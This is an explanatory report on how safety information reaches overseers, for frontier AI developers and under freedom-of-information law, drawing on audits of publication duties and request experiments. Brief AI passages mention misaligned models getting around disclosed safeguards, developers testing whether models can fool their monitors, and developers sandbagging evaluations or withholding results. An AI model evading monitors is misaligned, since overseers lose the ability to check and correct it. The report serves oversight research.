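# Proactive and on-request disclosure in AI safety reporting: what each brings to light

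## How do overseers learn about safety problems, and what do they need to know?

Safety disclosure is when a company that builds an AI system gives information about the system's risks to its overseers, the outsiders with a recognised role in checking the company. These overseers are regulators, legislators, courts, government testing institutes and independent assessors. They are most concerned with frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In proactive disclosure, the company releases information without being asked, either by choice or because a law requires it. In on-request disclosure, a member of the public or a regulator asks first.

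Whether disclosure is proactive or on request, overseers start at a disadvantage because developers hold most of the evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that much of this stays undisclosed. They add that the leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so an outsider who studies the public product may be studying a weaker one. Policymakers then face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, they may bring in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves society exposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by having companies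 disclose evidence and government bodies verify it.

Companies in other industries have long told the public something different from what their own research showed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing doubt. The evidence came out only through lawsuits decades later. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. These cases don't prove that AI developers will behave the same way, but they are a reason not to rely on developers alone to disclose the evidence they hold.

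### Five channels

Safety information can reach an overseer through publication, filed reports, requests, standing access or discovery by outsiders.

Publication is the simplest way for overseers to learn about safety problems. A water company, for example, posts its test results on a website, where anyone can read them. AI developers mostly publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards, and safety frameworks, which set out the developer's own rules for handling severe risks.

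A filed report goes to an authority under a rule or scheme, often in confidence. For example, a doctor who diagnoses measles confidentially notifies the local health authority. As Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, so the regulator knows something about a drug well before any pharmacy stocks it.

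On-request disclosure starts with an outsider, who has to know that there is something to ask for. This applies to a parent who asks the council for a playground's last safety inspection, and also to a tax office that asks a shopkeeper for receipts, even though the tax office has more power than the parent. Kwon and Casper find this weakness in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law. The bill would let regulators request code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already have to know which companies to investigate. A system that a company uses only internally gives them no outward sign that would prompt a request.

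Overseers with standing access don't need to make a new request each time they want information. An auditor with a desk and a login in a client's accounts department has this kind of access, as do the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the related powers of aviation regulators, who can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, who get privileged access to new products to judge their effects.

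Outsiders can discover safety problems without the company's cooperation, as when a customer falls ill and sues, a reporter obtains a memo, or an employee goes to the authorities. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms. This is most true of products in public use, which generate user complaints, research and press coverage. Purely internal systems generate none of these, so a whistleblower may be the only person able to discover a problem.

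### Voluntary or compulsory, public or confidential

Companies make some disclosures voluntarily and others because the law requires them. Both kinds include public and confidential disclosures.

| | Public | Confidential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its Codex coding tool to debug a training run | Anthropic and OpenAI giving British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety classifiers |
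| Compulsory | The summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models | The summaries of risk from internal use that developers send to California under SB 53 |

Both voluntary examples come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), who also argue for splitting the information by sensitivity. They would give the public high-level summaries and give regulators or trusted third parties the detail. They warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power could tip off competitors or push them to speed up, and that a full description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Kolt and colleagues divide the information by subject instead. Only governments would learn about training runs, but information on risks and safeguards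 would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute their own reports.

Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, would often put public disclosure first, because members of the public tend to notice harm first and governments have limited resources. They accept that some material should go only to an agency or a credible auditor. The choice depends a good deal on how capable the confidential recipient is. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act, and they concede that governments will have to develop these. A confidential report is of little use if the agency receiving it cannot understand it, and nobody else is in a position to notice the failure.

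### Publishing and asking under one law

For decades, freedom-of-information law has combined a duty to publish with a right to request information. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Launch of Report on Global Right to Information Stress Test* (2025) counts 140 countries with right-to-information laws. In the United Kingdom, the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* entitles anyone who requests information from a public authority to be told in writing whether the authority holds it. According to *The Guide to Freedom of Information* (2017) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requesters need not live in the country or give a reason, but the authority must justify a refusal. The right covers recorded information, including drafts, emails and CCTV footage, but not what officials remember. Section 19 adds the duty to publish. Every authority must maintain a publication scheme, which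 lists the classes of information it publishes or intends to publish. The authority must follow the scheme and review it from time to time. A regulator (since 30 September 2026, the Information Commission) approves each scheme.

In both Britain and the US, a request for information can lead to its publication. When someone requests a dataset from a British authority, the authority must also publish it, with any updated version it holds, unless it is satisfied that publication would not be appropriate. American agencies must post records that they have released to one requester and expect others to want. The Department of Justice's *Proactive Disclosure of Non-Exempt Agency Information* describes a "rule of three", under which an agency posts records after one request if it has received or anticipates two more. The US law's nine exemptions apply to both proactive and on-request disclosure,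 so a duty to publish does not override an exemption.

Darbishire explains in *Proactive Transparency* that a right to request information would not be enough by itself, because different people would know different things about their government, most would know very little, and officials would be overwhelmed with requests. Routine publication also makes it harder for an official to alter a record or later deny that it exists. But a right to request lets outsiders seek information that the authority did not think to publish, or did not want to. In practice, proactive publication gets less attention than requests, and the ICO's *improvements in proactive publication for public authorities* (2025) reminds authorities that the Act "isn't just about responding to requests".

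The British Act does not apply directly to private frontier developers, because it covers only public authorities, including companies wholly owned by the public sector. A citizen can still ask a public body for documents that a developer has sent it, because the Act also covers information that an authority receives, although the body may be able to withhold them under an exemption.

### What overseers of advanced AI need

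Kolt and colleagues drew up a broad list of what developers should report, and later work has added detail to parts of it. Six kinds of information matter most for severe risks.

Overseers first need results on dangerous capabilities, because so many other decisions depend on them. Kolt and colleagues include evidence that a system can deceive or manipulate people, carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or other weapons, plan over long periods or seek power. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds progress in automating AI research, arguing that governments must know when to restrain development before the most dangerous systems exist. Bommasani and colleagues want test scores to be accompanied by details of how long outside testers had with the model, how deep their access went, who paid them and whether the developer limited what they could say.

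Overseers also need to know how well the safeguards work, not just that they exist. Charnock and colleagues would ask a developer whether it has tried to get its model to fool the systems that monitor it, for example through prompting or further training. If a company lists its monitoring systems but hasn't tried to defeat any of them, overseers learn very little about the risk.

Incidents and near misses show what testing failed to catch. Kolt and colleagues' list includes deaths, serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches, as well as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are harder for outsiders to learn about because there is no victim to complain.

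Researchers now treat companies' internal use of unreleased models as a separate subject. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is based on the expectation that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Such a system may have fewer restrictions and more power than the public version. Kwon and Casper mention the ability to change experimental code and launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers state what tasks these models do, how long they run without human steering (from seconds to days), and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They deliberately include models that are also on public sale if the company uses them for privileged work such as AI research or safety testing.

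The main security worry is that outsiders or staff might steal model weights. Bommasani and colleagues report that it is unclear whether leading developers have adopted several protective practices, including access controls and insider-threat detection.

Finally, overseers need to know when a company departs from its own rules. Kolt and colleagues ask for the circumstances in which internal procedures "were not effective or were not adopted". This is probably the hardest information to get from a developer, because the developer would have to admit its own failures. Kwon and Casper say governments cannot reliably determine from outside whether a company follows its stated safety protocols for internal systems.

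### Four measures of yield

What a channel delivers is its yield, and a channel can do well or badly on four separate counts: coverage, timeliness, candour and checkability.

Coverage is the share of relevant companies, systems and events that a reporting channel picks up. Under-reporting occurs when events that should reach the channel don't. Timeliness is whether information arrives while an overseer can still use it. This is difficult for internal AI systems because a company can keep modifying them without a release date to mark the change, so a report may no longer describe the current system. Charnock and colleagues suggest new benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

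A candid report includes the bad news. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether companies would tell the government if they found that their systems were dangerous, and lists ways a developer could avoid finding out or avoid saying so. The developer could put little effort into drawing out a dangerous ability, give outside testers a weaker version of the model, skip a test or leave out a key result. In each case, every sentence of its report could still be accurate.

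Outsiders currently have little ability to test what developers say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that when assessors do see non-public material, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A single document can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework half marks for its promises to share information with governments and other companies. The passage does well on the subjects it covers, which include the model's characteristics, the design and results of evaluations, and plans for reducing the risk. But the developer writes only that it will "aim to" share relevant information with authorities, and that this "may" include those items. The developer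 also judges whether a model has reached the danger level, whether the remaining risk is serious enough and whether telling the government would help. If no warning came, an official who had read the framework could not tell whether no model had reached that level or the developer had decided to say nothing.

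## Do public bodies publish what freedom-of-information laws tell them to?

Most public bodies publish some of what freedom-of-information law requires, but few publish all of it. Regulators and auditors in Britain, Australia, the United States and India have checked, either by searching websites or by asking the bodies themselves, and found three kinds of failure. A council required to publish its contracts, for example, might publish nothing, post a list of contracts and not update it for six years, or post only a general statement that it "awards contracts to a range of suppliers".

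Anyone can spot a missing page within minutes. An old page is harder to spot because many pages have no date. A checker has to read a page to recognise that it is useless, and needs some idea of what the council could have published instead. Researchers therefore know much more about missing information than about useless information.

### Missing information

For *Publication schemes* (2023), the ICO, the British regulator, checked the websites of 200 public authorities, 20 from each of ten sectors. It chose those that had drawn the most freedom-of-information complaints in each sector in 2020–21, so they may be worse than average or may simply have been busier. Three quarters of the authorities had adopted the ICO's model publication scheme, including all the universities and central government bodies, but only 5 of the 20 schools and 1 of the 20 medical practices had done so.

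The ICO calls those last two figures, 25% and 5%, rates of compliance, but they measure only the share of bodies that had adopted a scheme. To find out whether the information itself was online, the ICO looked for three items per authority, picked at random from the ICO's published examples for that sector, such as a school's financial audit reports. Only 26% of authorities had published all three, and 6% had published none. Central government bodies, which all had schemes, had published an average of 1.65 of the three items, while schools had published 1.9. The items differed between sectors, so this comparison is rough, but a body can clearly have a scheme without publishing much, or publish a fair amount without a scheme. Still, across the whole sample, 75% of authorities with a scheme had published at least two of the three items, against 44% of those without one.

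A website check can't show whether an authority holds the missing item. This matters most for datasets, because the duty covers only those already released on request. The ICO found evidence of published datasets at 24 of the 200 authorities (12%), but some of the others may never have released one.

Scotland has its own law and its own commissioner, who hired the research company Craigforth to search websites as an ordinary member of the public would. *Monitoring Model Publication Schemes 2016/17* (Thornton, 2017) describes the 2017 audit, which covered 70 bodies, chosen at random within each sector. Of these, 66 had put their guide to information online, which lists what the body publishes. The researchers also looked for three types of information about decisions: minutes of meetings, agendas with their supporting papers, and strategies or plans. They found at least one type for 64 bodies,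 but all three for only 39. Supporting papers were the most common omission, although they often contain the reasons for a decision.

American agencies must post frequently requested records, as well as policy statements and staff manuals that affect the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Freedom of Information Act* (2018) that 15 of 18 agencies gave the public online access to such information. GAO looked more closely at three agencies for *Freedom of Information Act* (2021), reading internal policies, interviewing officials and searching websites. It stressed that the three were examples rather than a representative sample. In January 2021 the online library of the Department of Housing and Urban Development contained no frequently requested records. Officials had not been tracking which records people had requested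 three or more times, so they couldn't know what to post.

The Australian regulator found a better way to look for missing documents. Australian agencies must keep a disclosure log, a web page where they publish information within ten working days of releasing it to a requester, with exceptions for some personal and business information. In early 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, OAIC (2026), examined the logs of 30 agencies, which together had granted 75% of successful requests for non-personal information. It compared the logs with Right to Know, a website that publishes people's requests and the replies, and with its own rulings that agencies should release more. Sixteen agencies had left out something they should have published. Mismatched reference numbers may explain some of the gaps, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies for their side. But agencies could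 not claim they had nothing to publish when a missing document was on Right to Know, because they had already sent it to a requester.

### Out-of-date information

Only 39 of the 200 British authorities gave a date for the last review of their scheme, and a third of those reviews were more than five years old. The ICO also tested all 3,780 links in the schemes and found that 646 (17%) were broken. At one authority, 71 of 72 links did not work. The amount of outdated material is probably higher than the number of broken links, since a working link can lead to an old page.

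Scottish bodies had a similar problem. Craigforth repeated its "mystery-shopping" exercise with 71 bodies for the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Research reveals gaps in public sector publishing duties* (2018). Again, 94% had a guide online, but the Commissioner, Daren Fitzhenry, said some guides were "years out of date". The Commissioner's *Model Publication Scheme monitoring* found that only 35% of authorities showed when they had last updated their guide. Only 18% had a review date later than June 2017, when the Commissioner revised the model scheme that the guides follow.

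GAO found that one page listing the freedom-of-information requests the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had processed had no entries after 2010. The department's staff handbook for handling requests dated from 1991.

In Australia, late posting makes the logs out of date. The OAIC found that 20 of the 30 agencies had missed the ten-day limit at least once, and it couldn't judge another four. Many agencies gave only the date they released a document to the requester, so its staff checked saved copies of the logs in the Internet Archive to see whether entries had appeared on time. The longest delay they could measure was 302 days. In May 2026, the Australian National Audit Office also found that none of the three agencies it audited had posted every entry on time.

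### Information of little use

Some Australian log entries gave only a reference number. Others mentioned a "briefing" without giving its subject. At five of the 30 agencies, more than a fifth of entries had too little detail for a reader to tell what the document was. Four agencies offered no downloads, so readers had to request documents that the agency had already released to someone else.

Similarly, the ICO found that some files authorities had labelled as datasets were reports containing already analysed figures, whereas the duty covers raw data. In Scotland's 2016 exercise, which also covered 70 bodies, 94% had a guide online. But the Scottish Information Commissioner reports that researchers judged the published information adequate at only 41% of bodies for procurement and contracts, and 46% for spending and salaries. The 41% and 46% figures don't separate bodies that published nothing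 from those that published too little.

An agency can meet its formal duty to publish and still leave out important information. In October 2025 the Australian regulator looked at 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Mondaq reports that all 23 met the basic publication requirement. But only four acknowledged using automation and none had published its policies on automation, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

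India comes closest to checking every category at every body. Section 4 of its Right to Information Act lists what public authorities must publish, and the Central Information Commission, the national regulator, asks them to complete a third-party audit through its online portal. Each body first marks itself on a long list of items, then an auditor marks the same items. The Quint's *Why So Secretive* reports that in one audit, 35% of the bodies scored below 60% and received an E, the lowest grade. *Third Party Transparency Audit under the RTI Act, 2005* (2025), from the Government of Puducherry's Elections Department, reports a much higher score of 90.3% for 2024–25, though a single office can't establish a national trend.

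A high mark may not mean much. The Central Information Commission's *Self appraisal report for Year (2024-25)* awards 1.28 marks for publishing the organisation's name and address, and the auditor's only remark on that item is "YES". The auditor can also come from the body being audited, as in the *Self appraisal report for Year (2024-25)* (2026) of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

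| Study | Missing information | Out-of-date information | Information of little use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICO, 200 websites, 2023 | Yes, for three items per body | Partly, from dead links and review dates | Only for datasets |
| Scottish Information Commissioner, 70 or 71 websites a year, 2016–18 | Yes, for selected subjects | Partly, from dates on guides | Partly, in 2016 |
| GAO, three US agencies, 2021 | Yes | Yes, where auditors opened the pages | No |
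| OAIC, 30 disclosure logs, 2026 | Yes, by comparison with outside records | Yes, for late entries | Partly, from descriptions of documents |
| Central Information Commission, yearly audits | Yes, item by item | Depends on the auditor | Depends on the auditor |

None of these studies measured candour. An auditor using these methods would not notice if a hospital published every performance report on time and in full but the reports covered only the wards that did well. Public Health Scotland raised this point in a later consultation on the Scottish law. It said authorities should publish an "equal balance" of what has not gone well and what they would like to highlight, according to the Scottish Government's *Access to information rights*.

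### Agencies reporting on themselves

Australia's longest run of figures comes from the agencies' own answers to a questionnaire in 2012, 2018 and 2023. Tydd (2024), in *Information Publication Scheme*, reports that 196 of 209 agencies replied in 2023 and that the survey company contacted some of them to verify their answers. At least 95% said they published basics such as annual reports and their organisational structure. Fewer published information that people might use to challenge a decision:

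| Share of agencies that say they publish | 2012 | 2018 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and policies used in decisions affecting the public | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| Ways for the public to comment on policy proposals | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Information they routinely release on request | 86% | 79% | 73% |

Agencies have a reason to overstate their performance, so the true levels may be lower. Overstatement can't easily explain the fall since 2012 unless agencies have become more honest, but the mix of respondents did change. In 2012 the survey company copied 51 of the 191 responses from a parent agency to a smaller one, and by 2023 only eight were copies.

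Australian law requires each agency to review its publication scheme from time to time, and the regulator accepted a completed survey questionnaire as that review. On this basis, 94% of agencies had reviewed their schemes, but only 18% had done so before they received the survey.

The same survey found that 95% of agencies published released information in a disclosure log, but the 2026 website check found gaps in 16 of 30 logs. Both results can be right, because an agency whose log has gaps can still honestly answer that it has a log.

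Agencies' counts of what they publish are even less reliable. In the 12 cases where the OAIC could compare the number of log entries an agency reported with the number online, only two matched. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's freedom-of-information office reported 89,687 proactive disclosures in 2018 and eight in 2019. Officials told GAO that they had probably counted each line of a dataset as a separate disclosure until a new manager changed the method. The housing department reported zero for three consecutive years, then admitted that this was wrong and that it didn't know the real number.

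Regulators' totals can also be incomplete. The Wire (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a campaign group, found 611 public authorities missing from the Indian Commission's annual report for 2024–25, although the Commission had claimed that 100% of authorities had submitted their statistics. These statistics are separate from the section 4 audits, but the Commission oversees both.

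### Why the gaps persist

Publication duties often name broad categories. The British model scheme has seven, including "How we make decisions" and "The services we offer", so a body can publish something under each heading but omit what readers most want to know. Some respondents to the Scottish consultation said authorities treat the scheme as a "tick box" exercise, and 45 of the 60 people and organisations that answered the question wanted the law updated. The legal minimum may also be low. García-Tabuyo, Saez-Martin and Caba-Perez (2017) compared laws around the world in *Proactive disclosure of public information* and concluded that legislators had chosen to require little online disclosure.

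Vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because Australia's ten-day rule is very precise and two thirds of the agencies in the 2026 check still broke it. The precision did let the regulator prove the breaches from outside, which would be much harder with a heading like "How we make decisions".

Small bodies often blame a lack of staff, and the British figures partly support this explanation. The medical practices in the ICO's sample averaged 62 employees and the schools 84, and these two sectors did worst. However, the parish councils averaged two employees, and 12 of the 20 earned a "good" score from the ICO. Eleven central government bodies earned the same score, in a sector that averaged nearly 21,000 employees. Large agencies also account for many of the Australian delays, since the 2026 check covered all the main government departments.

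Having experienced staff seems to matter more. The American housing department had lost several experienced freedom-of-information staff and replaced them with people from other offices who had little or no experience of the work. In India, junior and middle-level officers prepare and update the disclosures, according to an audit report from the Department of Animal Husbandry and Dairying (2026). Extra staff may not be enough. Australian agencies had an average of 5.3 people working on their publication schemes in 2023, up from 3.4 in 2018, but the share of agencies publishing routinely released information fell over the same period.

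Weak enforcement fits the evidence better. The ICO described its policing of publication schemes as "mostly reactive", meaning it waited for complaints. Its 2023 study was its first proactive look across the public sector, roughly two decades after the duty took effect. The Scottish Commissioner said in response to the consultation that his office had had difficulty monitoring and enforcing the current model, and he proposed replacing it with a simple duty to publish, backed by an enforceable code. In the United States, the Justice Department office that oversees the law had asked agencies reporting zero disclosures to confirm the figure, but not to explain it. Some had good reason to report zero, since 14 of the 25 agencies that did so in both 2018 and 2019 received fewer than ten requests a year on average.

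Complaints could make up for weak enforcement, but hardly anyone complains. Tydd found that Australian agencies recorded only two complaints about their publication schemes in 2022–23. Officials at the Veterans Health Administration, the third agency in the 2021 American study, said they had received no complaints about their failure to count disclosures properly. The lack of complaints doesn't mean that readers are satisfied. A third of Australian agencies' websites didn't explain how to complain, and many respondents in Scotland believed that people rarely use publication schemes because they prefer search engines. Someone who can't find a document has no easy way of knowing that the law required the body to publish it, and may give up or file a request.

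### What happens when regulators check again

Individual bodies acted when the ICO contacted them. In 2025 the ICO reported that it had checked the websites of more than 70 authorities for publication schemes and found 18 without one. After it contacted them, all 18 took steps to comply. Another 13 authorities had not published statistics on how well they complied with the Act, and all 13 now do. Some authorities that the ICO had never contacted heard about the work and updated their schemes anyway. The ICO did not report how useful the new material was.

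General surveys have a weaker record. In Scotland, 94% of bodies had a guide online in 2016, 2017 and 2018, which left little room to improve. But Thornton found that the share of guides within three clicks of the home page fell from 80% to 67% between the first two audits. The researchers drew a fresh sample each time, so a body that did badly had little reason to expect another audit. The Australian regulator planned a second survey for 2014 but dropped it when the government announced that it would abolish the regulator, though it ultimately did not. By 2018 several measures had fallen. But the share of agencies that said all or most of their documents met web accessibility standards kept rising, from 50% in 2012 to 82% in 2023.

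Disclosure logs have also improved since the OAIC reviewed them in 2021. In that review, 2 of 38 agencies gave both the date they released a document and the date they posted it. In 2026, 10 of 30 did. Outsiders can easily catch late posting at those agencies by comparing the two dates.

The clearest improvement came in the United States, where GAO made eight recommendations in 2021 and tracked each one until the agency had acted on it. It has now closed all eight, though two required evidence from as late as August 2026. One recommendation was for the Justice Department to press agencies that reported no disclosures, and it began requiring them to give a reason, but 26 agencies still reported none for 2020. The housing department changed more, writing a new disclosure policy in 2023 and reporting 25,189 disclosures by its freedom-of-information offices for 2024. That total deserves some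 caution, given the aviation agency's experience with counting. The housing department's request logs are better evidence because anyone can open them, and by August 2026 they ran through the 2025 financial year.

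## What do freedom-of-information requests bring out that publication does not?

A freedom-of-information request can obtain documents that a public body is unlikely to publish, such as officials' briefing notes. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) answered a request for its notes on reforming the Freedom of Information Act and for minutes of related Cabinet Office meetings, releasing some of the material and withholding the rest. Partial release is also the most common result in the United States, but about half of all requests there end before an official decides what to release.

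### What happens to a request

The requester first has to describe the information well enough for an official to find it. For *Barriers to freedom of information*, Mabillard, Esposito and colleagues asked all 581 Belgian municipalities in March 2023 for the explanatory note from their last council meeting, with its appendices. Forty-four refused because they found the request too vague, although it named a single meeting. Another 50 said the law did not apply to them. They had confused a new duty to publish such notes, which did not yet cover them, with the duty to answer requests.

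An official then searches for the records. American agencies closed 29.7% of requests in the 2025 financial year because they found none, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Some of those requesters probably asked the wrong agency or wanted records that never existed. Other searches may have missed the record, and the requester can't easily tell. Officials can also keep information out of the files. Mabillard and colleagues cite research suggesting that decision-making tends to move into informal networks, where it leaves fewer documents to request.

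If the search succeeds, the official checks the records against the law's exemptions. Privacy accounts for 61% of the exemptions that American agencies cite, and law-enforcement techniques for another 23%. The agency usually blacks out the exempt passages and releases what remains:

| Outcome of US requests, 2025 financial year | Share |
| --- | --- |
| No records found | 29.7% |
| Closed for another procedural reason, such as a duplicate or improper request | 19.8% |
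| Refused in full under an exemption | 3.2% |
| Released in part | 37.7% |
| Released in full | 9.5% |

Agencies rarely refuse a request outright, and far more requests fail because the agency finds no records. But "released in part" could mean that the agency removed one phone number or nearly every line.

A dissatisfied requester can appeal, though few do. American agencies received about 32,000 appeals in the same year, roughly two for every hundred requests they processed, and took an average of 94 days to decide them. The Office of Government Information Services, the federal ombudsman for these disputes, handled 6,061 cases (OGIS, 2026). Appealing can be much harder elsewhere. Cicatiello, De Simone and colleagues (2024), in *Response, awareness and requester identity in FOI law*, explain that an Italian requester appeals first to the same administration that refused, then to a court.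 Going to court requires a lawyer, and a first decision takes about two years.

### Refusals and delays in Britain and the United States

British central government bodies granted 37% of resolvable requests in full between January and March 2026 and withheld 32% in full, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Resolvable requests are those on which a body could make a decision, so they exclude requests for information it does not hold. *Government transparency hits new record low* (Democracy for Sale, 2025) reports that the share granted in full fell from 57% in 2010 to 29% in 2024, so the latest figure is a partial recovery.

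British bodies have also become faster, answering 89% of requests on time in early 2026, up from 76% a year earlier. They improved even though requests to government departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks people's use of AI is probably one of the causes of the rise.

In the United States, requests rose by 14% to a record 1.7 million. By the end of September 2025, agencies had 339,671 overdue requests, 27% more than a year earlier and over three times as many as in 2015. A simple request took 49 days on average. The legal limit is 20 working days, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances.

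Twenty-five large agencies also lost 16% of their full-time freedom-of-information staff in fiscal year 2025, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Department of Education lost more than half of these staff, and its backlog grew by 84%. The Small Business Administration increased its freedom-of-information staff by half and cut its backlog by 73%. Staffing doesn't fully explain the changes in backlogs, though, since the Treasury lost 39% of its freedom-of-information staff and its backlog barely changed.

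Some waits for records are so long that the right to request them means very little. Mabillard and colleagues recount that in 2018 Canadian officials set a due date in March 2098 for a researcher's request for records of a police investigation.

### Does the legal right make a difference?

In *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni tested whether public bodies answer a legal request more readily than a polite question. In June 2015 they emailed 4,312 parish councils, the lowest tier of English local government, where a part-time clerk often does all the administration. They asked each council for a list of its councillors and their responsibilities, and asked it to make the list public. They randomly chose which councils received a formal freedom-of-information request and which received an email stating that it was not one. The researchers sent the emails from a campaign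 group they had set up, sent no reminders, and counted replies for almost two months.

Of the 2,152 councils that received the formal request, 438 (20%) replied, compared with 199 of the 2,160 (9%) that received the informal one. About 9% of councils sent the list in response to the formal request and about 3% in response to the informal one. The legal label doubled the chance of a reply, but four in five councils still didn't answer a request that the law gave them 20 working days to deal with. Worthy and colleagues suspect that some emails went to junk folders or dead addresses and that busy clerks put others aside.

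Two of the three researchers later repeated the experiment with Dutch colleagues, writing by post to every municipality in the Netherlands. The reply rate was 89% for the formal request and 65% for the informal one. Dutch municipalities are much larger than English parishes and have professional staff, which may explain why so many more replied. Slovak municipalities were also more likely to send information when the request mentioned the law.

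Mentioning the law in a request can make officials less likely to reply. Cicatiello and colleagues emailed 307 large Italian municipalities to ask how many identity cards they had issued in 2018. Some emails were plain, some cited the law, some carried a lawyer's signature and some did both. In the north, 44% of municipalities gave a complete answer to the plain email, compared with 69% to 77% for the other versions. In the south, only 16% ignored the plain email, but 41% to 48% ignored the others. The researchers suggest that where corruption is higher and institutions are weaker, officials may see a legally informed requester as a threat and decide it is safer not to reply.

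Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same request to 248 agencies across all 50 American states. They found that the strictness of state law only partly explained which agencies disclosed, and that an agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered.

Most of these experiments asked for harmless information, so they provide little evidence of how a body would treat a request for evidence of its own failures. Cicatiello and colleagues report a closer test in Arizona, where David Cuillier asked 106 police agencies for reports on their use of force. An assertive letter got responses from 67%, and a friendly one from 49%. Who asks probably matters more than the tone. Worthy and colleagues describe an American study in which federal agencies were far more responsive to requests from a congressional committee than to similar requests under freedom-of-information law.

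### Do requests lead to more publication?

Worthy and colleagues counted 34 councils that made the list public after a formal request and seven after an informal one. They take this as a sign that clerks support openness beyond what the law requires. The evidence is thin, because the count includes councils that had already published the list and others that only said they would, and nobody checked whether they did. The Dutch experiment found a larger effect. Among municipalities with no such chart online, 33% published it or promised to after a formal request, compared with 12% after an informal one.

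In a 2016 experiment, researchers asked Slovak municipalities for complete local election results, including the votes for losing candidates. Zagrapan and Spáč (2019), in *Determinants of Proactive Disclosure of Information at the Municipality Level in Slovakia*, later searched 2,799 municipal websites for the same information about the 2018 election. Municipalities that had received a formal request two years earlier were no more likely to have published it. A single request may not be enough to change what a municipality publishes, and election results may be a special case.

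However, municipalities that had answered in 2016 were about six percentage points more likely to publish the full 2018 results, so the two forms of openness do seem to be correlated. The later the researchers looked after the election, the fewer results they found, which suggests that some municipalities had taken them down. A request might still recover information that has been removed from a website.

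The link was weaker in England. Councils that published their expenses were somewhat more responsive, but those with a publication scheme were not reliably so. Michener and Nichter, cited by Mabillard and colleagues, found that municipalities adopted transparency rules after a neighbour was audited but did not get better at answering requests.

A Swiss study, *Does freedom of information contribute to more open administrations?* (Mabillard and Keuffer, 2022), has a much larger sample but is a less direct test. It found that, among 2,222 municipalities, those in cantons with a freedom-of-information law did not publish more online than those in cantons without one, although publication was slightly higher where the law had been in force for a long time. Because the study examined whether a right to request exists, not how well municipalities answer requests, it cannot show whether municipalities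 that publish more online also give better replies.

Even the effect of the law is hard to isolate, as an earlier analysis of the same municipalities shows. In *What Drives Online Transparency Practices at the Local Level?*, Mabillard and Keuffer (2020) scored each municipality's website on 20 items, including the budget, the tax rate and councillors' outside interests. Municipalities in cantons with a freedom-of-information law scored slightly lower than those in cantons without one. Mabillard and Keuffer suggest that some cantons passed their laws after political scandals, while others saw no need for one because they were already fairly open. Because the websites were examined only in 2018, the study can't distinguish that explanation from an effect of the law itself. The comparison is also limited because only about a tenth of the municipalities were in cantons without a law.

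### Who makes requests?

Journalists and campaigners make a minority of freedom-of-information requests. GIJN's *How Well Do Online Freedom of Information Tools Actually Work?*, a summary of a 2014 review, cites an American study in which the media made 6% of requests, non-profit organisations 2% and commercial interests more than 60%. Mabillard and colleagues cite a similar finding by the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka, that commercial requesters made over two thirds of requests at six federal regulators. The share was higher in one British study, where charities, campaigners, the media and political parties together made 37% of requests.

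Reporters often can't wait 20 or 30 days for a reply, and they may lose an exclusive if the answer appears online. In a Scottish survey of 705 civil society organisations, 49% feared that a request could damage their working or funding relationships. An organisation that depends on an agency for money may therefore not send a request, even when it knows exactly what to ask for.

### Should agencies publish more instead?

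Kwoka and two other American legal scholars, David Pozen and Michael Herz, regard the request system as costly and poorly targeted, and want agencies to publish more without waiting for requests. American agencies spent about $661 million on freedom-of-information work in the 2025 financial year, or roughly $400 per request processed, and fees covered less than 0.4% of that total. If dozens of companies want the same inspection report, an agency could save money by posting it once.

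Defenders of requests reply that publication leaves officials to choose what the public sees. David Cabo, who launched a Spanish website for making requests, calls some official openness "transparency theatre", in which governments score well by publishing things like a minister's name and contact address. Officials may also resist a decision to publish. *Transparency or Apparent Transparency in Dutch Municipalities* examines decisions to make public the personal policy views recorded in municipal documents. Council members felt that transparency had improved, but they missed some of the ways administrators were resisting.

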